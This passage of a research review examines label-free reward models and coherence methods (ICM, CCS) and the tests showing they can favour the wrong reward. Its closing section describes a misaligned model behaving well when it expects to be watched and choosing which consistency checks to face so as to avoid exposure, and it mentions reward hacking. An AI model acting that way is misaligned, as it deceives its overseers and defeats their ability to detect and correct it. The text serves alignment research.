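Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 7.7 points. Accuracy rose by 16.1 points on maths questions and by 5.4 points on safety, which the training text did not cover. Fan and colleagues report that their reward models also matched or exceeded strong supervised ones of similar size at improving answers to maths problems.

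The benchmark gains should be discounted somewhat. The baseline is the same network before training, when its scoring layer was still random, and the gains are measured at the point in training when the benchmark score was highest.

To see what such a rule rewards, consider the score that would minimise the loss if the network could express any function. Up to a constant for each beginning, it is

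$$s^*(p,r) = \log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r)},$$

which measures how much more often a continuation follows this beginning than it occurs in general. Suppose two continuations of a proof are equally common overall, but the correct one follows this beginning nine times as often as the wrong one. Then the correct one scores $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points, higher. If a popular mistake follows the beginning more often than the right step does, the mistake gets the higher score. The rule therefore favours correctness only to the extent that the web text is correct.

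The choice of rejected text also matters. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only at the ends of sentences, the overall gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They explain that this version had to discard many passages, so the ones left in a batch came from unrelated documents. A model can reject an unrelated continuation by its topic alone, but telling apart neighbouring passages from one document, which share a topic, requires closer attention to meaning.

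### Real captions ranked above altered ones

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to images and make the rejected text harder to spot. They take human-written captions and change a detail, such as the colour of a fence. The original caption should then score higher than the altered one. In other cases, they shuffle the caption's sentences, attach the end of another caption, or swap in the caption of a different image.

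The reward model is deliberately small. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, processes the image and the response, and a single linear layer turns its activations into a score. Training adjusts only 2,048 parameters in the 2-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues take the activations from an intermediate layer, which scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer in one test. They chose that layer based on its accuracy on a labelled benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench.

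The largest version did at least as well as GPT-4o on three benchmarks:

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on Qwen3-VL 32B | 72.4% | 73.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 65.8% | 72.8% | 59.7% |

Only the lead on VL-RewardBench is larger than chance could easily explain, and the choice of layer makes Multimodal RewardBench an unfair test. On MMRB2, Qwen3-VL reached 64.6% when asked directly which response was better. The linear layer takes less compute to run, but it was less accurate on MMRB2 than asking the model directly.

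A model trained only to rank each image's own caption above the captions of other images got 99% of its training comparisons right but scored slightly below the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. An unrelated caption is easy to reject by topic, so this result fits the explanation that Fan and colleagues give for their sentence-boundary result.

Even the careful alterations did not settle whether longer responses should score higher or lower. About two thirds of the altered captions had the same length as the originals, and most of the rest were shorter. On a group of safety and bias questions where length happened to predict the answer, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version 18.7%. The smaller one had learned to give longer responses lower scores, and the larger one did the opposite. Both had trained on the same captions with the same rule,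 so the difference came from the networks. Li and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they trained one network on different subsets of the alterations, which gave similar scores on one benchmark but not on another.

They also tried ranking responses by correctness. They had a model write 16 responses to each prompt, used automatic checks to sort them into right and wrong, and trained the linear layer to rank the right ones higher. Compared with the model's default captions, captions chosen with this reward model were 5.1 percentage points less likely to mention objects absent from the image. The versions trained on altered captions had brought no such improvement, but they scored higher on VL-RewardBench, with 66.9% for the 2-billion-parameter version and 68.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version, against 61.5% for the new one. They used the same check for absent objects to select the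 training pairs and to measure the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

### Where human judgement still enters

All five studies avoid asking people to compare outputs for training. They still depend on people in other ways:

| Study | Task description or rule | Labelled data behind design choices | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | "More helpful and harmless"; opposite claims cannot both be true | Preliminary results behind the choice of eight starting labels | Human text |
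| Alizadeh and colleagues | A separate claim for each kind of moral question; ICM's consistency rule | None reported beyond ICM's defaults | Human text |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Instructions to judge each step strictly; a limit on uniform answers | Checks of how the limit affects accuracy | Human text and instruction tuning |
| Fan and colleagues | The true continuation is best; mathematical web text is a good source | RewardBench 2, used to compare versions and find peak scores | Human text, plus instruction tuning for some models |
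| Li and colleagues | The original caption is best; a list of permitted alterations | Multimodal RewardBench, used to choose the layer | Human text and images, and instruction tuning |

Earlier training is probably the largest of these inputs. Pretraining text contains a vast number of human judgements in the form of reviews, corrections, advice and arguments about what is right, although not as labelled pairs. Instruction tuning adds examples of the responses developers want. In the first three studies, the task description then selects one of the standards the model has learned. Changing "more helpful" to "more entertaining" would give ICM a different target for the same outputs.

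The last two studies also fit the term "unlabelled outputs" only loosely, because people wrote most of the text that the reward models learned to prefer. Ranking human writing above machine writing failed badly when Li and colleagues tried it on image captions. A reward model trained to rank people's captions above a model's captions of the same images got only 36% right on Multimodal RewardBench, and it tended to choose captions that described objects that were not in the image. The two kinds of caption differed in length and style as well as accuracy, and the rule rewarded all of these differences.

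Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles an assistant should follow, that ICM label which responses follow them better, and that people then check whether the model applies the principles as intended. This check needs far fewer labels than training does. For example, 100 human comparisons would be enough to estimate a reward model's accuracy of 68% to within about 9 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a reversed reward, but not to confirm a lead of 2.5 points over crowd labels.

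## Tests in which the favoured reward is the wrong one

On everyday questions about truth and helpfulness, the labelling that is most coherent under a pretrained model is often close to the one people want. Researchers have built tests in which the two differ, and tests in which several reward functions look equally good until they are compared on new outputs.

### A preference that the outputs cannot reveal

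Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for ICM, their method of searching for coherent labels. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", which counted as the better poem. ICM received only the poems and an instruction to judge which was better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it did no better than random guessing.

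No other method that uses only the outputs could do well for every reader. A second reader who dislikes poems about the sun would have been given the same filtered pairs and instruction, so a label-free method would assign the same labels for both readers. Its average accuracy over the two would always be 50%. For example, if it agreed with the first reader on 90% of pairs, it would agree with the second on 10%. It can beat chance for one reader only if earlier training has made that reader's preference more prominent than its opposite.

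As with Ganev and Aitchison's curated images, how the data was selected is evidence about what the selector cared about. A program that looked for a word found in exactly one poem of every pair would find "sun". But this does not show whether the reader likes or dislikes the sun, and finding that out takes at least one label.

Wen and colleagues did not measure how many labels would teach a model this preference, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose there are a million candidate rules, and each wrong rule agrees with the reader on half the pairs. Each label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so about one wrong rule is left after 20 labels, and the expected number is below 0.01 after 27. Rules that nearly match the right one take longer to eliminate. If "prefer the poem that mentions the sky" agrees with the reader on 90% of pairs, it has about a 1% chance of surviving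 labels on 44 random pairs. A single correct label would eliminate it if we chose a pair on which it disagrees with the reader. A neural reward model doesn't work through a list of rules, so it might need many more labels.

Wen and colleagues accept that ICM depends on salience, but they are most interested in tasks that people find hard to judge, where a concept may be salient to a model but not to its labellers. For example, they tested whether Llama could tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were an estimated 60% accurate. A model trained on ICM's labels reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for one trained on the correct labels.

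### Rival features that are just as consistent

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that CCS, an earlier method that looks for consistent answers in a model's activations, can confidently find the wrong thing, which is more dangerous than finding nothing.

CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ or $p^-$. Training minimises the sum over all questions of

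$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term pushes one of them towards zero, which prevents the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could set $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for odd ones. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so a probe that gave all the right answers could not achieve a lower loss.

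A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. Choose any set of answers. Wherever the probe's current answer differs from the chosen one, replace both probabilities with one minus themselves. The probe now gives the chosen answers, and its loss is unchanged. (This uses a corrected loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

The theorems show that misleading probes can exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three language models. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the CCS probes' accuracy at judging whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, and many of them instead identified the added word perfectly. Principal component analysis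 (PCA) and clustering, two standard methods for finding structure in data, did the same, though neither uses the consistency condition.

Other experiments used more realistic distractions. When the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her errors on companies and were accurate on everything else. Such a probe could easily pass an ordinary accuracy test, because if one text in fourteen were about a company, a probe that was wrong only on those would still get 93% right.

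A classifier trained on the correct labels worked well in all these experiments. The activations therefore contained the right answer, but the consistency condition did not favour it over the alternatives.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that more sophisticated methods would have the same problem. Representing what different people and groups believe helps a language model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Wen and colleagues reply that ICM goes beyond logical consistency by also requiring each label to be predictable from the others. This rules out arbitrary labellings, which CCS allows. But Alice's opinions are also highly predictable, because a model given a few examples labelled with her view can copy the next label from the prompt.

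### Stress tests of coherence methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this concern on a wider range of methods. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on ICM. They used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a related method that takes less compute, instead of ICM. The model labels some examples, reads them as context while labelling others, and repeats the process several times. They cite an earlier comparison in which the two methods produced similarly accurate labels, so the results are indirect evidence about ICM.

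The first tests used pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. The researchers added a distracting feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

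Another test used public political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked about factual accuracy, nearly all the methods still matched the leaning labels better, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. In a test on comments from news sites, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely. A clear task description therefore does not guarantee that a method will find the feature it names.

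The mix of outputs matters too. Canavan and colleagues gave the methods sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. A probe trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 87% with the larger of two language models, but only 67% with the smaller. Real outputs may well be this unbalanced, since most of what a deployed model writes is harmless.

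The methods were also too confident about questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and measured how much of the variation in the methods' scores came from the maths. A method that was equally confident about both kinds of statement would get about 50%, and no label-free method reached 60%. Preference data also contains pairs on which people reasonably disagree, and overconfident pseudo-labels could turn those disagreements into firm preferences.

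There were two attempted remedies: combining many probes, and adding a small amount of supervision from an easier task. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports more favourable results for ICM. The researchers used survey questions with two opposite options, such as "Agree" and "Disagree", and asked a model about each option separately. They counted its answers as stable if it marked exactly one option as true. Models that read examples labelled by ICM gave more stable answers than models that read correctly labelled examples, and they were also highly accurate. Coherent labels might be expected to produce coherent answers, so the stability result is weak evidence about cases where a coherent alternative is wrong. The accuracy result is better evidence that ICM found the intended opinions on these surveys.

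### Equal benchmark scores, different rewards

Reward models can also disagree after training on human labels. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels. They did this for three tasks and three sizes of model. On held-out labels, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

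When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, compared with 94% for two random pickers. The disagreement grew as researchers trained a language model against one of the reward models, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak. This training produced unusual responses, for which the labels gave less guidance because they covered ordinary ones.

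Disagreement between reward models on a trained model's unlabelled outputs is useful because it can show where the labels leave the reward uncertain. Agreement is less informative because the models can share errors. Averaging several reward models, or penalising outputs on which they disagreed, worked better than using one, but shared errors still allowed some reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality. The agreement filter in LEASE would miss shared errors like these.

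Li and colleagues found a similar problem with their label-free reward models for images. They ranked altered captions by how easily CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, could detect each change. They then trained one reward model on the quarter of the data with the most detectable changes and another on the quarter with the least detectable, using 15,000 pairs for each. Both reward models used the same frozen 2-billion-parameter network, so only a linear scoring layer differed.

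| Test | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The two models nearly tie on the first benchmark but differ by 6.4 points at recognising hallucinations (descriptions of things that are not in the image). The hallucination test has 749 pairs, so this difference is nearly three standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The reasoning test has 317 pairs, and its 6.6-point difference is less than two standard errors. In a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter network, the model trained on visible changes led by 4.4 points on hallucinations and by 1.6 points on the first benchmark.

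Li and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. For each training pair, they subtract the activations for the altered caption from those for the original. With a simple penalty on large weights, the optimal scoring layer points in the direction of a weighted average of these differences, with more weight on pairs that are still hard for the layer to rank correctly. Two sets of alterations that change the activations in different ways therefore produce different rewards, even if one benchmark does not distinguish them.

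Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to which reward model would choose the best outputs. Li and colleagues tested this on hard questions about images, where the answer a model gave most often was wrong 32% of the time. Choosing answers with the 2-billion-parameter reward model was 3.6 points more accurate than with the 8-billion-parameter one, which had the higher benchmark score. The researchers advise developers to test a reward model on samples from the language model they plan to use it with.

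### Checking a compatibility assumption before using it

Developers can check a compatibility assumption in at least four ways. All four need some labels, but mostly for testing, so they may require far fewer labels than training would.

One test compares a well-supported reward with rewards known to be wrong. A researcher can train a reward model on a similar task that has plenty of labels, then compute its compatibility with the unlabelled outputs. The researcher does the same for the wrong rewards, such as one for length or one for agreeing with the user. If a wrong reward scores higher, the assumption would favour it on this task and may do so on the intended one. This comparison would have exposed the problem in the example with accuracy and length. CCS doesn't need the experiment, because Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature can score the same as the truth.

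Wen and colleagues came close to this test when they compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. But random errors make labels less coherent, so they are easy to rule out with a coherence score. Labels that always favour the longer response would be a harder test, because they are coherent too.

One test compares accuracy with and without the unlabelled outputs at different numbers of labels. Suppose that adding the outputs raises accuracy from 60% to 68% with 50 labels, but lowers it from 77% to 72% with 5,000. The assumption used to learn from the outputs probably reduces variance but excludes the intended reward. A test with only 50 labels would show only the improvement.

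Wen and colleagues varied the amounts of human-labelled and unlabelled data separately. Increasing the unlabelled pairs from 512 to 5,000 raised accuracy on RewardBench from 74% to 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 63% to 69% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They did not train a reward model on both kinds of data together, so the results do not show how many human labels the unlabelled pairs would save.

Another test is to repeat the training with the unlabelled outputs replaced by an equal number from another task or another model. If the improvement stays the same, it probably comes from better features or extra training. If it disappears, it depended on something specific to the original outputs, although that could still be better features for the task.

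A similar test can show whether a reward model learns the intended distinction from constructed comparisons. Li and colleagues trained an image reward model to prefer images that matched a prompt over images made for unrelated prompts. It agreed with the benchmark's judgements 52.7% of the time, slightly less than the 53.2% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. When the rejected images were made for the same prompt with one detail changed, agreement rose to 56.0%.

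**Test pairs should separate the intended feature from its rival.** If the better response is also the longer one in 90% of pairs, a reward for length gets 90% right, and only about ten of 100 random pairs would distinguish quality from length. In a test set where the better response is longer exactly half the time, the reward for length gets 50%. Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often a probe agreed with the distracting feature, which helps distinguish a method that has learned nothing from one that has learned the wrong thing.

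Researchers have carried out these tests to different extents:

| Test | Who has done it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Well-supported reward against known rivals | Wen and colleagues, in part | The rival was random error, and they compared accuracy rather than compatibility |
| Different numbers of labels, with and without outputs | Park and colleagues in simulated control; Lee and colleagues and *PerSPL* on language models | The language-model studies compared only a few label counts |
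| Mismatched outputs | Wang and colleagues with GRAM; *PerSPL*; Li and colleagues with unrelated captions and images | Better features could still explain some of the differences |
| Pairs that separate rival features | Farquhar and colleagues; Canavan and colleagues | Most of the tasks concerned truth or classification rather than human preferences |

These tests can only detect rival reward functions that somebody has thought of. Canavan and colleagues warn of silent failures in tasks such as detecting when AI systems break the law in ways people would not notice. Without correct labels for those cases, a label-free method could seem to work until it failed badly.

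### When the model behind the outputs is misaligned

Wrong starting labels harmed ICM only moderately, but the underlying model was an ordinary pretrained one that could correct them. If the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers do not want, its later judgements may be biased in the same direction as the wrong labels they are meant to correct.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open problem in the research agenda of its Alignment Project, where it calls methods such as ICM "consistency training". In *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, AISI asks whether such training could remove misalignment that a model already has, and whether related Bayesian methods could separate aligned solutions from misaligned ones. In *Learning Theory*, it asks whether consistency training still works when a model's weights are adversarial to human values. It gives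 the example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly well beyond that task.

A coherence score could favour a misaligned solution because bad aims can be as coherent as good ones. Suppose a model has learned to treat flattering answers as better. It predicts each label with 80% probability when the labels always favour flattering answers, and 70% when they always favour honest ones. Neither labelling contains contradictions, so with ICM's starting weight of 50, the flattering labelling scores higher by $50\ln(0.8/0.7)$, or about 6.7 points per label. Adding more unlabelled pairs of the same kind would only increase its total lead.

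Treating the outputs as the product of optimisation doesn't solve the problem either. A misaligned model might behave well whenever it expects people to be watching. If its observed outputs are just like those of an aligned model, they are equally likely whether the model is aligned or misaligned. As with the two readers of poems, telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as labels on situations where they would behave differently.

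AISI also points out that current methods check consistency only between questions with obvious counterparts, such as the same pair in reverse order. In general, the model would have to find the related questions itself. Researchers do not yet know whether consistency on a subset of fixed size is enough to ensure consistency everywhere. A misaligned model that chose which questions to compare might avoid the ones that would expose it.

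Canavan and colleagues did not test models that deliberately interfere with these methods. Researchers could train a model to have a known bad aim, then check whether the labels that are most coherent under that model serve that aim. AISI proposes a similar exercise in which one team builds a reward model with a hidden flaw and another team tries to find the flaw.
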